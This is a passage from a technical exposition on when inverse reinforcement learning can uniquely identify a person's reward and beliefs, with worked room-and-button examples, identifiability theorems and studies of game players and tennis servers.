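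In other problems, the swap can leave part of the ranking unchanged. Suppose there are four rooms, numbered 0 to 3, in which the person presses R with probability 9/10, 1/2, 3/4 and 1/2, respectively. In room 0, R leads to room 2 and L to room 3. In room 1, R leads to room 0 and L does nothing. In room 2, R does nothing and L leads to room 1. In room 3, neither button does anything. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the rewards for rooms 0 to 3 are −1.204, −0.693, 0.811 and −1.792. After the swap they are −1.204, −0.693, −2.485 and 0.405. The swap reverses the order of rooms 2 and 3, but the person still prefers room 1 to room 0.

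A third button can remove the mirror images. Suppose each of the three rooms also has a button for staying put, and the person knows all the wiring and has the true-ring values. In room 0 they would press stay, R and L in the ratio 1 : 2 : 6. Every room now offers all three destinations, so the probabilities in any one room determine all three values up to a constant. Reversing the sign of these values would no longer match the probabilities. Of the 3⁹ = 19,683 deterministic models, only the 6 relabellings fit. Across those 6, any ranking of the rooms by value is still possible.

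### When the links join all the states

If the links connect all the states, the cycle test determines v up to one constant, and with it the reward. If the graph has several pieces, each has its own free constant, and the analyst can't compare values between pieces. A state that no action leads to has no links, so it is a piece by itself. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* therefore requires that every state have an action leading to it and that the links connect all the states.

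Fu and colleagues call a transition model decomposable if links connect all its states. They state their uniqueness theorem for decomposable models in general, but their proof works only for deterministic ones. They compare two state-only rewards that fit, whose value functions differ by some function of the state, and show that the expected value of this function after an action must be the same for every action in a state. From this, they conclude that the function has the same value at all states that can come next. This follows if each action leads to a single next state. But suppose L leads to room 0, and R leads to room 1 or 2 with equal probability. Then the function's value at room 0 only has to equal the average of its values at rooms 1 and 2.

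Cao and colleagues correct the theorem in their Corollary 4. With deterministic transitions, each row of the matrix ΔT(a) contains either only zeros or a 1 for one state and a −1 for another, so a vector that all these matrices send to zero must have equal entries at each such pair of states. If these pairs connect all the states, only constant vectors meet this condition. Otherwise, some non-constant vectors do too. They rename the property "reward-decomposable", because "decomposable" is a confusing name for models that do not split into parts. The property fails exactly when there are sets of states A and B, with B neither empty nor containing every state, such that the person is in A at one step if and only if they are in B at the next. One can then add c to the reward of states only in A, subtract c/γ from those only in B, and add c(1 − 1/γ) to those in both. This changes no choices,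 because the reward added in A is always followed at the next step by a deduction that cancels it after discounting.

Later work has kept the original condition. *f-IRL* (2020), which learns a reward by matching the states the demonstrator visits, proves its own uniqueness theorem for any decomposable model, and that theorem has the same gap when transitions are random.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead propose a condition on a single matrix P, which contains the transition probabilities between states under the demonstrator's policy. They require P − I to have rank n − 1, where n is the number of states. Their counterexample to decomposability has three states. The demonstrator never leaves the first or third, and moves from the second to each of the three with probability 1/3. All the states are linked, but P − I has rank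 1 rather than the required 2.

Averaging over actions discards the information that matters here. Suppose the second state has three actions, each leading to a different state, and the person takes them equally often. Their choices then show that all three states have the same value, so the reward is unique even though the rank is 1. In the ring of four rooms, the rank is 3, which satisfies the condition, but the analyst can't compare the rewards of even and odd rooms. The rank condition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient when transitions are deterministic.

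An environment can often be made decomposable by letting the person stay put. Fu and colleagues point out that adding this option in every state is enough if the person can get from any state to any other, because each state is then linked to every state it leads to. In the ring of four rooms, adding the option in just one room links the even rooms to the odd ones.

In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) similarly advise that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse wants from its path through a maze should design the maze so that the mouse can stay where it is. They study decisions over a fixed number of steps, with known deterministic transitions and a reward that may depend on the action but not on time. When every state and action can lead to every other, the reward is unique up to a constant for long enough horizons if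 and only if no number greater than 1 divides the lengths of all the cycles. Letting the mouse stay still in just one place creates a cycle of length 1, which guarantees this.

Kim and colleagues' cycles are journeys that the mouse can make, not cycles of links, and their condition is weaker. Cao and colleagues give an example in which A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. The journeys A–B–A and A–C–B–A have lengths 2 and 3, so Kim and colleagues' condition holds. But only B and C are linked, so with an infinite horizon even a state-only reward isn't unique.

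### A unique reward that is wrong

Fu and colleagues also use swapped buttons to show why a reward should not depend on the action. Pressing button a takes a person from a starting state to state A, pressing button b takes them to state B, and they return to the start after either. The reward is 1 for being in A and −1 for being in B. A reward of 1 for pressing a and −1 for pressing b produces the same behaviour. If someone then swaps the buttons so that a leads to B, a person with the action-based reward keeps pressing a and visits B every time, whereas a person with the state-only reward switches to b.

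Here, the buttons change in the world and the planner knows it. A state-only reward gives no such protection if the demonstrator was already confusing the buttons. Suppose the person in the three rooms believes the wiring is swapped and has the reward (0.405, −1.540, −3.989). An analyst who assumes T = P applies the cycle test to the true ring. The test passes, and the analyst finds the reward (−2.079, −0.560, 2.485). If the analyst gives this reward to a robot that can choose one room and stay there, the robot chooses room 2, the person's least favourite.

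AIRL would make the same mistake. The example meets all the conditions under which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* proves that AIRL recovers the reward, but the proof assumes that the demonstrator's Q values are based on the environment's transitions. The recorded next states come from the true ring, so at its optimum AIRL returns the true-ring reward. The analyst would need other evidence to distinguish the two explanations, such as what changes after the person is told how the buttons work.

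AIRL also needs deterministic transitions for a reason unrelated to beliefs. Its score for a transition, g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), depends on the next state s′, while the ideal score, log π(a|s), depends only on the current state and the action. If an action can lead to several states, there may be no g and h that produce the ideal score on every transition. The lecture note discusses a variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that replaces h(s′) with its expected value under a learned transition model. This removes the mismatch, but the reward is unique only if the actions also differ enough in their results to rule out every other value function.

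### Testing with a finite record

Because of sampling error, the exact cycle test rejects practically everything, including the truth. For a single cycle, the analyst can compare the sum of the log-odds with its standard error, as before. A likelihood-ratio test handles several cycles at once:

1. For a given deterministic model, choose v to make the observed actions as probable as possible. With two actions, this is an ordinary logistic regression, in which the differences in v are the coefficients.
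2. Calculate the log-likelihood of the record at this v, and again with the observed frequencies as the probabilities.
3. Double the difference. If the model is right and the record is long, the result approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with n(m − 2) + c degrees of freedom, one for each condition.

With three rooms and a connected graph, the test has one degree of freedom and rejects at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 3.84. If the 1,000 presses from before had included 60 presses of R in room 0 instead of 50, the observed frequency would be 0.30, and no model would pass the exact test. The statistic for the true ring would be about 1.1, so the test would not reject it. If 0.30 were the true probability and the share of presses in each room stayed the same, the sum round the ring would reach two standard errors after about 3,600 presses.

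Tolerance also allows wrong models to pass. In 24 of the 729 models, the buttons have the same effects in room 0 as in room 2, and room 1 offers a different pair of destinations. Under these models, the person must press R equally often in rooms 0 and 2. With the original 1,000 presses, the frequencies are 1/4 and 1/3, the statistic is 4.6, and the test rejects all 24. With 500 presses in the same proportions, the statistic is 2.3 and these 24 models also pass, raising the total from 12 to 36.

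The problem gets much worse if there are more rooms and the analyst searches through all deterministic models. With two buttons and n rooms, a policy passes exactly under some model if and only if some signed sum of its log-odds is zero. Each log-odds can enter the sum with a plus, with a minus or not at all, and reversing all the signs makes no difference, so there are (3ⁿ − 1)/2 sums to consider. For three rooms these are the 13 planes, but for ten rooms there are 29,524 sums. If the log-odds are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the sum closest to zero is typically about 0.0001 away from it, and detecting the difference would take billions of presses. So although a random policy over ten rooms fails under every deterministic model in theory, in practice an analyst who searches for long enough will find one that fits. If the analyst instead tests a single wiring that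 was chosen before looking at the data and whose links connect all the rooms, there is only one sum to check, and a wrong wiring is much less likely to pass by chance.

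## Fixing the reward and solving for the believed transitions

Sometimes an analyst knows what a person wants but not what they believe. Rawat and Rust give the example of chess, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The analyst then has to find a transition model T under which the observed policy is soft-optimal for the known reward.

If we fix the reward first, sometimes no transition model explains the observed policy, even though we can find a reward that explains it under any transition model. A constant reward, as we saw, makes the person take all actions equally often. More generally, if the reward depends only on the action, every state has the same value and the person behaves the same way in all of them, whatever they believe about the transitions. The person in the three rooms presses R with probability 1/4, 6/7 and 1/3, so no reward of this kind explains their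 choices.

### When the states differ enough in reward

Suppose the reward is a state-only reward ρ(s). Its span is its largest value minus its smallest. Let π_max and π_min be the largest and smallest probabilities that the policy gives to any action in any state. If

span(ρ) ≥ (λ/γ) log(π_max/π_min),

then some T makes the policy soft-optimal for ρ.

For the proof, we look for a T whose value function is v = ρ + k, where k is a constant. The inversion formula requires

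λ log π(a|s) = ρ(s) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) − v(s).

Substituting v = ρ + k cancels ρ(s) and leaves a condition on the reward that the person expects in the next state:

Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) ρ(s′) = k(1 − γ)/γ + (λ/γ) log π(a|s).

Some distribution over next states has this mean exactly when the right-hand side lies between the smallest and the largest ρ. Over all states and actions, the right-hand sides cover a range of length (λ/γ) log(π_max/π_min), and changing k shifts them all by the same amount. If the span of ρ is at least as long as this range, some k puts every right-hand side between the smallest and the largest ρ. The analyst can then let each action lead to either the best or the worst state, with probabilities that give the required mean.

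In the three rooms, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the largest action probability is 6/7 and the smallest is 1/7, so a reward span of 2 log 6 ≈ 3.584 is enough. Suppose the person gets 4 in room 1 and nothing elsewhere, so ρ = (0, 4, 0). Any k from 3.892 to 4.308 works. With k = 3.95, the believed chance of landing in room 1 is (3.95 + 2 log π(a|s))/4.

| Room and button | Observed probability | Believed chance of landing in room 1 | Where the button really leads |
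|---|---|---|---|
| 0, R | 1/4 | 0.294 | Room 1 |
| 0, L | 3/4 | 0.844 | Room 2 |
| 1, R | 6/7 | 0.910 | Room 2 |
| 1, L | 1/7 | 0.015 | Room 0 |
| 2, R | 1/3 | 0.438 | Room 0 |
| 2, L | 2/3 | 0.785 | Room 1 |

The person can divide the remaining probability between rooms 0 and 2 in any way, because those rooms have the same value.

To check the table, we solve the problem forward from ρ and these beliefs, starting with a value of zero in every room. The first round of the soft Bellman equation gives v = ρ + 0.693. Later rounds give ρ plus 2.322, 3.136, 3.543 and so on, and the gap to 3.95 halves each time. In room 0, the final values are Q(0,R) = 0.5 × (3.95 + 4 × 0.294) ≈ 2.564 and Q(0,L) = 0.5 × (3.95 + 4 × 0.844) ≈ 3.662. Their exponentials are about 12.98 and 38.95, so the person presses R with probability 1/4, as observed. The same calculation gives the observed probabilities in the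 other rooms.

This person expects to land in room 1 after about 716 of every 1,000 button presses, but lands there after only 350. They never learn from this because their beliefs are fixed in the model.

The six chances in the table are the same whichever room is the favourite. If the reward is (4, 0, 0) instead, they are the believed chances of landing in room 0. If it is (0, −4, 0), they are the believed chances of avoiding room 1. So the policy fits both someone who wants only to be in room 1 and someone who wants only to avoid it.

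### When the states differ too little

A reward with a small span can't explain strong preferences between actions. Under a state-only reward, λ times the log-odds between two actions equals γ times the difference in the expected value of the next state, which is at most γ span(v). The span of v is limited too. The value of a state is its own reward plus a term for the future, and that term lies between λ log m + γ min v and λ log m + γ max v. Hence span(v) ≤ span(ρ) + γ span(v), or span(v) ≤ span(ρ)/(1 − γ). So within any state,

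log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) ≤ γ span(ρ)/(λ(1 − γ)).

The largest log-odds in the three rooms is log 6, so a state-only reward needs a span of at least 1.792.

That leaves a gap between 1.792, which is necessary, and 3.584, which is sufficient. An exact condition closes it. Let D be the largest log-odds within any state, π_max(x) the probability of the most frequent action in state x, and π_min(y) the probability of the rarest action in state y. When the policy is not uniform, a suitable T exists exactly when there are two states x and y with

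ρ(x) − ρ(y) ≥ λD(1 − γ)/γ + λ log(π_max(x)/π_min(y)).

To see that this is necessary, let x be the state with the highest value and y the one with the lowest. No action can have an expected next value above v(x) or below v(y). Applying the inversion formula to the most frequent action in x and the rarest in y gives

(1 − γ)v(x) ≤ ρ(x) − λ log π_max(x) and (1 − γ)v(y) ≥ ρ(y) − λ log π_min(y).

The log-odds also require γ(v(x) − v(y)) ≥ λD, and combining the three inequalities gives the condition. Conversely, if the condition holds, the analyst can set v(x) and v(y) equal to these limits and give every other state the value ρ(s) − λ log π_min(s) + γv(y). The formula then requires expected next values that all lie between v(y) and v(x), so a T in which every action leads to x or y with suitable probabilities produces them.

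For rewards of the form (0, h, 0), h must therefore be at least log(108/7) ≈ 2.736. The smallest span that works for any state-only reward in this example is log(27/2) ≈ 2.603, with room 0 the best and room 2 the worst.

All these conditions compare the reward with the temperature λ. If λ is unknown, any state-only reward that isn't constant can explain any policy, because the analyst can always assume a low enough temperature. A reward of (0, 1, 0), for example, works in the three rooms when λ is 0.365 or less.

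### Watching the same person do several tasks

Even when the reward is known, the policy leaves most of the beliefs undetermined. T has nm(n − 1) dimensions, and the policy gives only n(m − 1) independent probabilities. In the three rooms, this leaves 12 − 3 = 9 dimensions of beliefs for a typical reward that can explain the policy under some T. With 10 states and 5 actions, it leaves 410 of 450.

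More data could come from other tasks, in which the same person uses the same buttons for a different known reward. The policy changes from task to task, but T stays the same. With K tasks, the policies supply Kn(m − 1) numbers, so a method that is to recover every possible T needs

K ≥ m(n − 1)/(m − 1).

This is 4 tasks in the three rooms, and 12 tasks with 10 states and 5 actions.

Meeting this bound doesn't guarantee success. If the person thinks that every action could lead to every state, no number of tasks is enough. To show this, we write the inversion formula in matrix form as

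r(a) = λ log π(a) + (I − γT(a))v.

Take any n × n matrix N whose rows sum to zero and for which I − N is invertible, and let

T′(a) = T(a) + (1/γ)(I − γT(a))N and v′ = (I − N)⁻¹v.

The rows of T′(a) still sum to one, and I − γT′(a) = (I − γT(a))(I − N), so (I − γT′(a))v′ = (I − γT(a))v. The same reward and policy therefore satisfy the formula with T′. N doesn't depend on the reward, so a person who believes T′ behaves exactly like one who believes T in every task. If all the entries of T are positive and N is small enough, the entries of T′ are positive too. N has n(n − 1) free entries, so at least 6 of the 12 dimensions in the three rooms remain unknown no matter how many tasks the analyst observes.

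For example, suppose one person thinks each button moves them in the intended direction with probability 0.8, leaves them where they are with probability 0.1 and moves them the wrong way with probability 0.1. Another person thinks these probabilities are 0.63, 0.335 and 0.035. (Here N has 0.1 on the diagonal and −0.05 elsewhere.) If both get a reward of 1 for being in room 0, both press L in room 1 with probability 0.573. The second person thinks the buttons are less reliable but expects to stay longer in a good room, so they think room 0 is worth 0.990 more than the other rooms, compared with 0.842 for the first person. The two differences in belief offset each other under every reward r(s,a).

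The analyst can recover the person's beliefs when the person considers enough transitions impossible. Suppose the analyst has n − 1 tasks whose value functions, together with the constant vector, are linearly independent. Then every T′ that fits all the policies has the form above. To prove this, we define a matrix A that maps each v to the corresponding v′ and leaves constant vectors unchanged. Then (I − γT′(a))A agrees with I − γT(a) on n independent vectors, so the two matrices are equal, and N = I − A⁻¹.

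With these tasks, T is unique if, for every pair of states s and s′, the person thinks at least one action a cannot lead from s to s′. Let x be the column of N for s′. Since T(s′|s,a) = 0, T′(s′|s,a) can be nonnegative only if x(s) is at least γ times a weighted average of the entries of x. This holds for every s, including the one where x is smallest, so the smallest entry is at least γ times itself and can't be negative. So no entry of N is negative, and since its rows sum to zero, N = 0.

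The true ring satisfies this condition because the two buttons never lead to the same room. Two tasks, one with reward 1 in room 0 and one with reward 1 in room 1, are enough to show that the person knows the ring. That is fewer than the four that the count requires, because the count leaves out the constraint that probabilities can't be negative. The belief that the buttons do nothing fails the condition. If rewards depend only on the room, someone who holds this belief presses both buttons equally often in every task, as does someone who thinks both buttons lead to the same random room.

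The rest of T is also unique if we know what the person believes about a single action a₀ in every state. T′(a₀) must then equal T(a₀), so (I − γT(a₀))N = 0, and N = 0 because I − γT(a₀) is invertible. Similarly, knowing the anchor action's reward determines the rewards of all the other actions.

### Learning beliefs in a grid and a landing game

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) estimated the believed transition model T from behavior on tasks with known rewards. Their method fits a separate Q function for each task and a single T for all tasks, making the observed actions as likely as possible while penalizing violations of the soft Bellman equation. The analyst can then assume the estimated T when inferring the reward of a new task.

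Reddy and colleagues warn that using a single task can lead to a degenerate answer, in which the person always expects to reach the best possible state, whatever they do. A person with exactly this belief would take all actions equally often. But a slightly different belief, in which only the actions the person favours lead to the best state, can fit well. The beliefs in the table above are close to this, since in each room the person believes the more frequent button has at least a 0.78 chance of leading to room 1.

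They first tested the method on simulated users in a 7-by-7 grid, where four buttons move the user one square in different directions. Each of the 49 squares was the target of one task. The simulated users confused the buttons, either in the same way everywhere or differently in different parts of the grid, but otherwise acted near-optimally. With 1,000 demonstrations per task, the method learned the users' beliefs accurately, and more so as the number of tasks grew. These beliefs are of the recoverable kind, although recovering every possible T would take 64 tasks by the count above, because the users believed that each button had a definite effect and no square had all four buttons leading to the same place.

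Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T by assuming that the user expects each button to do what one of the buttons really does. In the grid, this reduces the number of free probabilities from 9,408 to 588. The restriction improved the estimates when the user had mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere, but its effect varied when the mix-up differed between places.

In another simulation, the user had to steer a point to a target but ignored inertia, believing that the arrow keys set the point's velocity when they changed its acceleration. The method recovered this belief. A third simulation used the grid again to compare two ways of inferring rewards from users who had mixed up the buttons. Using the T learned on known tasks gave accurate rewards, but assuming T = P did not.

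In one test, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites was a separate task, and each participant gave five demonstrations per task. To represent the participants' beliefs, Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random settings of seven parameters of the game's physics, such as engine power and game speed, and estimated a probability for each setting. Game speed mattered most, and the participants played as if the game were slower than it was.

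The researchers then helped the participants with a program that used the estimated beliefs to work out where the player expected each action to take the spacecraft, and carried out the action that would really take it there. Each participant played 45 episodes with this help and 45 without, in an order that varied between participants. With help, they landed successfully significantly more often (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crashed significantly less often (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

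These results show that the estimated T was useful, but they are weaker evidence that the participants believed it. Someone who knows the true speed but reacts slowly might play the same way, and might also benefit from the help, which reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people who know the real dynamics may plan with a simpler model because the real one is too hard to use. This may not matter for predicting their actions, but someone trying to correct their beliefs would be targeting a false belief they don't hold.

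### What tennis players believe about their serves

In professional tennis, the reward is known and the stakes are high. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) models a server who chooses whether to aim at the receiver's left, right or body. The reward is 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. The server's choices follow the softmax rule, which the paper derives from unobserved shocks. The remaining unknowns are the server's beliefs about how likely the serve is to land in and how likely they are to win the rally if it does.

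The tennis model has 298 states, which record the score, whether this is a first or second serve, and the directions of the last two first serves. An arbitrary T would have 265,518 free probabilities, but the rules of tennis determine how the score changes after each outcome. Only the two chances for each state and direction are therefore unknown, which leaves 1,788 unknowns. The policy supplies 596 numbers, still too few to determine them, so Anderson and colleagues describe the two chances with logit formulas that have 32 parameters. Rawat and Rust likewise say that these beliefs are identified by a known reward together with parametric restrictions.

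On a second serve, the server loses the point by either missing the serve or losing the rally, so the server's choice depends only on the chance of avoiding both. Even if we know the policy exactly, we can't use it to separate the chance of missing the serve from the chance of losing the rally. Any separate estimates for second serves must come from the assumed formulas.

The paper first tests whether elite players choose serve directions well, given the actual outcomes of their serves. In equilibrium, every direction the server uses should give the same chance of winning. For 9 of 10 pairings of top players, the paper rejects the hypothesis that the chances of winning the point are equal. Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by always choosing the best direction, if Djokovic didn't adapt.

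To explain these apparent mistakes, Anderson and colleagues fit three models, in which the server tries to win the whole service game, the current point or the current serve. For each model, they estimate the beliefs that best explain the server's choices. The whole-game model nearly always fails because it requires servers to be much too pessimistic about their chances. The point model usually fits best, and in it servers choose almost optimally given their estimated beliefs. They conclude that the mistakes come mainly from false beliefs rather than an inability to optimize.

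This conclusion depends on the 32-parameter limit. If beliefs were unrestricted, even the model in which the server considers only the current serve would fit any policy. The analyst could set the believed chance of winning with direction d to c + λ log π(d|s), for some constant c and a λ small enough that all these chances stay between 0 and 1. The analyst can use the data to reject one goal in favour of another only because the formulas force the server's beliefs to be similar across many states.

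Researchers also disagree about whether the players make mistakes at all. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) studied nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates fit equilibrium very closely. Anderson and colleagues reject equal chances so often because they allow the outcome of a serve to depend on the directions of earlier serves. Without this dependence, they reject equal chances for only 2 of the 10 pairings.

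The known reward is also open to doubt. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, uses data from the same source, the Match Charting Project, but assumes that players maximize perfectly and estimates what they want. The study concerns how much risk players take on a serve, not its direction. A player in this model may value a point won in a long rally more than one won with an unreturned serve. Dupuy estimates such a preference for 119 of 151 players, with statistical significance for 76. Without it, players would win about 0.4 percentage points more of their service points. An analyst who assumed that players care only about winning would have to explain the same cautious serves differently, for example by a false belief about the risks.

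Asking the players might not settle the matter. In an experiment with collegiate players, *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) compared players' named targets with where their serves were centred and with the best targets for their accuracy. The named targets were systematically too aggressive, but the players' actual aim was much closer to optimal. An analyst who relied on the named targets would have attributed to the players a mistake they mostly didn't make.

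## Using behaviour from several environments, horizons or discount rates

In this section, the reward is unknown but stays the same while the transitions or the discount factor change, unlike in the last section, where a known reward changed from task to task and the beliefs stayed the same. An analyst can't determine the reward from one policy, because the value of an action combines its immediate reward with the value of what it leads to later. If the actions lead somewhere else, or if the person cares less about the future, only the second part changes. An analyst who sees the policies from before and after such a change can therefore try to separate the two parts.

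### Two policies and one reward

Suppose that π₁ is soft-optimal under T₁ and γ₁, that π₂ is soft-optimal under T₂ and γ₂, and that both have the same reward r and temperature λ. Each policy gives an inversion formula for r. Setting the two formulas equal leaves

λ log(π₁(a|s)/π₂(a|s)) = γ₁ Σₛ′ T₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) − γ₂ Σₛ′ T₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′) − v₁(s) + v₂(s).

These are nm linear equations in the 2n unknown values v₁ and v₂, and any solution gives a reward through the inversion formula. (Cao and colleagues print v₁ instead of v₂ in the second sum.)

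Two solutions differ by functions w₁ and w₂ that satisfy

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σₛ′ T₁(s′|s,a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σₛ′ T₂(s′|s,a) w₂(s′) for every s and a.

Constant functions always solve this, because adding a constant to the reward changes no choices. Cao and colleagues call the two problems "value-distinguishing" if w₁ or w₂ is constant in every solution, in which case the other is constant too. They show in Theorem 2 that, for such a pair, at most one reward explains both policies, up to a constant.

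Rolland and colleagues turn this into a condition that a computer can check. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁T₁(a) and I − γ₂T₂(a) side by side, then stack these blocks for all actions. The reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the resulting matrix, with nm rows and 2n columns, has rank 2n − 1. In 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the matrix always had the required rank of 35.

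Suppose the person in the three rooms knows the true ring, and someone then swaps the wires and tells them. For this pair of environments, adding the equations for R and L shows that w₁ − w₂ in each room is γ times its average over the other two rooms, so it must be zero. Subtracting them shows that w₁ + w₂ is the same in every room. So w₁ and w₂ are constant, and the reward is unique. The state-only reward (−2.079, −0.560, 2.485) and log π both fit the policy before the swap, but they lead to different policies after it. The person's reward is the state-only one if they now press R with probability 3/4, 1/7 and 2/3, and log π if they keep pressing the buttons as before.

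The system has nm equations, but only 2n − 1 of them are needed to find the values. The remaining n(m − 2) + 1 are conditions that the two policies must meet if a common reward exists. In this example, the only condition is that the three log-odds have the same sum before and after the rewiring.

### Two discount factors

The transitions can also stay the same while the discount factor changes. To solve this case, let κ = γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂ and μ = v₁ − v₂. The equations become

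λ log(π₁(a|s)/π₂(a|s)) = Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) κ(s′) − μ(s).

Comparing two actions in the same state eliminates μ. This determines κ up to a constant if the only vectors that every ΔT(a) maps to zero are constant. Any action then gives μ, and v₂ = (κ − γ₁μ)/(γ₁ − γ₂). Rolland and colleagues note that the same condition on ΔT(a) makes a state-only reward unique when only one policy is available. The ring of three rooms meets this condition but the ring of four doesn't, so watching people with different discount factors in the ring of four would never show how much they like even rooms compared with odd ones.

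Dividing by γ₁ − γ₂ magnifies errors when the discount factors are close. For given errors in κ and μ, the error in v₂ is 50 times as large with discount factors of 0.50 and 0.49 as with 0.50 and 0. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that a system with a unique solution may still be ill-conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. They suggest checking the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second smallest, because the free constant always makes the smallest zero. For the true ring and the swapped ring with γ = 0.5, this ratio is 2.5/0.866 ≈ 2.9, which is harmless.

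Cao and colleagues tested the theorem on the random problem where they had obtained wrong rewards from one exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95. When they added a second exact policy, for a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six starting points, apart from small numerical errors.

When the analyst estimates the transitions, the rank of the estimated matrix is unreliable because tiny errors can raise it. Rolland and colleagues prove that the true matrix has the required rank if the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds ε√(2m) max(γ₁, γ₂), where ε bounds the error in each transition matrix. This condition accounts for the analyst's errors about the environment, but not the demonstrator's.

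### Rewards that no environment reveals

Some parts of a reward cannot be identified, however many environments the analyst uses. Suppose the state includes the weather, which neither the actions nor the rest of the state affect. A person who likes sunshine gets the same enjoyment from it whatever they do, so adding any function of the weather to the reward does not change their choices in any environment. Rolland and colleagues call such variables exogenous and prove that their presence always prevents identification.

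Their example models a firm that chooses how much to invest, given its capital and a productivity level it can't influence. The model has 400 states, so the required rank is 799, but two environments that differ in how much productivity fluctuates give a rank of only 552. The reward becomes exactly identifiable if the analyst assumes it is a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. No weighted sum of these is a nonzero constant, so this assumption also fixes the additive constant that is usually left undetermined.

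An analyst who only wants to predict behaviour may not need the missing parts of the reward. If watching the person in a third environment would not narrow down the reward further, every reward that fits the first two environments predicts the same policy in the third. Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition for this, which holds in the investment model even when productivity shocks are 15 times as large as in the more volatile of the two observed environments. They also tested a windy grid with 400 states and exogenous wind. Behaviour under four different wind distributions was enough to predict behaviour under others, although the reward was still not unique.

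### Choosing the environments

An analyst who can design the environments needs very few of them. Amin and Singh consider a strictly optimal demonstrator with a state-only reward, and an experimenter who can set every transition probability. The experimenter proceeds in two stages:

1. Pair up the states. In each state of a pair, one action stays there and the other moves to the partner, so the person's choice shows which they prefer. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and a similar knockout finds the worst.
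2. Make the best and worst states inescapable. In every other state, let one action stay there and let the other lead to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The choice shows whether the state is worth more or less than this gamble. Adjust α by repeated halving, separately for each state.

Each environment tests all the pairs or all the gambles at once, so the number of environments grows with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision. A problem with 1,000 states and a precision of 0.001, on a scale from 0 (worst state) to 1 (best state), takes about 30 environments.

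Experimenters usually have a fixed list of possible environments. For this case, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that picks the environment with the largest guaranteed reduction in the volume of the set of fitting rewards. The rule needs at most N ln(V/ε) environments to come within ε of the best possible choice of N environments, where V is a bound on the initial volume. Their experiments also show how little a single environment can reveal. They used mazes on a 10-by-10 grid in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. When they tried a standard selection heuristic with many single mazes and settings, even the best combination of maze and settings gave an average error of more than 5 for the square it estimated worst.

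*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers soft-optimal demonstrators and finite data. In each round, its method picks an environment from a fixed list and observes a few demonstrations there. It goes through the list in order until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment where behaviour depends most on the aspects of the reward that are still uncertain after the previous demonstrations.

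The paper measures error by how much worse a policy trained on the learned reward performs than the optimal policy, in the least favourable environment on the list. It proves a bound on this loss that, up to logarithmic factors, is inversely proportional to the total number of demonstrations. The bound grows with the number of reward dimensions that the listed environments can reveal, but the length of the list affects only the warm-up. If the experimenter instead keeps going through the list in turn, the bound grows with the length of the list. An environment outside the list may add further error that more demonstrations from the listed environments can't reduce.

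In one experiment, the method chose from 10 random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and the learned rewards were then tested in 1,000 new environments. When some of the 10 were much more alike than others, the method's loss after 100 demonstrations was 0.136, compared with 0.196 for taking turns and 0.244 for using a single environment. When all 10 differed about equally, the method did little better than taking turns, with a loss of 0.029 compared with 0.032. Skipping the warm-up lowered the method's loss of 0.136 to 0.126, although the proof requires a warm-up.

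The advantage was larger in a set of 100 mazes, where the method without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking turns did with 100. This method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator who can't reach any goal moves at random, which shows that they place the same value on every square they can reach.

### Deadlines

A deadline can take the place of a second environment. If the reward doesn't change over time, the person's last action depends only on immediate rewards, and each earlier action depends on a longer future. Suppose that nothing more is gained after the last period. The log-odds in that period are then the differences in immediate reward, divided by λ. One period earlier, the person also considers where the action leads. With v for the value function in the last period and the earlier notation for comparisons with a reference action,

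λ (Δlog π(a) one period before the end − Δlog π(a) in the last period) = γ ΔT(a) v.

For example, the person who knows the true ring and has the reward (−2.079, −0.560, 2.485) makes their last press at random, because both buttons give the same reward. One press earlier, they press R with probability 0.179, 0.907 and 0.319 in the three rooms. The log-odds of R are −1.522, 2.282 and −0.760, each half the difference in reward between the rooms that R and L lead to. An analyst who knows T can infer that room 2's reward is 3.04 higher than room 1's and 4.56 higher than room 0's.

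This example assumes that the analyst sees both presses from every room. Cao and colleagues extend the result of Kim and colleagues to random transitions and any known final reward, for a person who always starts in the same state. Their Theorem 4 requires every state to be possible at the time of the last decision. The analyst also calculates, for each sequence of actions, the discounted time the person can expect to spend in each state. If these lists of times span all n dimensions, the reward is unique up to a constant.

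With deterministic transitions, their Corollary 1 gives a sufficient number of periods. Suppose the person can reach every state from the starting state within d moves. If they can also stay in the starting state, d + 1 periods are enough. If they can't stay but can make two round trips from the starting state whose lengths p and q have no common factor greater than 1, d + pq periods are enough. For someone who starts in room 0 of the true ring, d is 1 and the round trips have lengths 2 and 3, so the corollary gives 1 + 6 = 7 periods. A direct check of the conditions in Theorem 4 shows that 3 periods are already enough.

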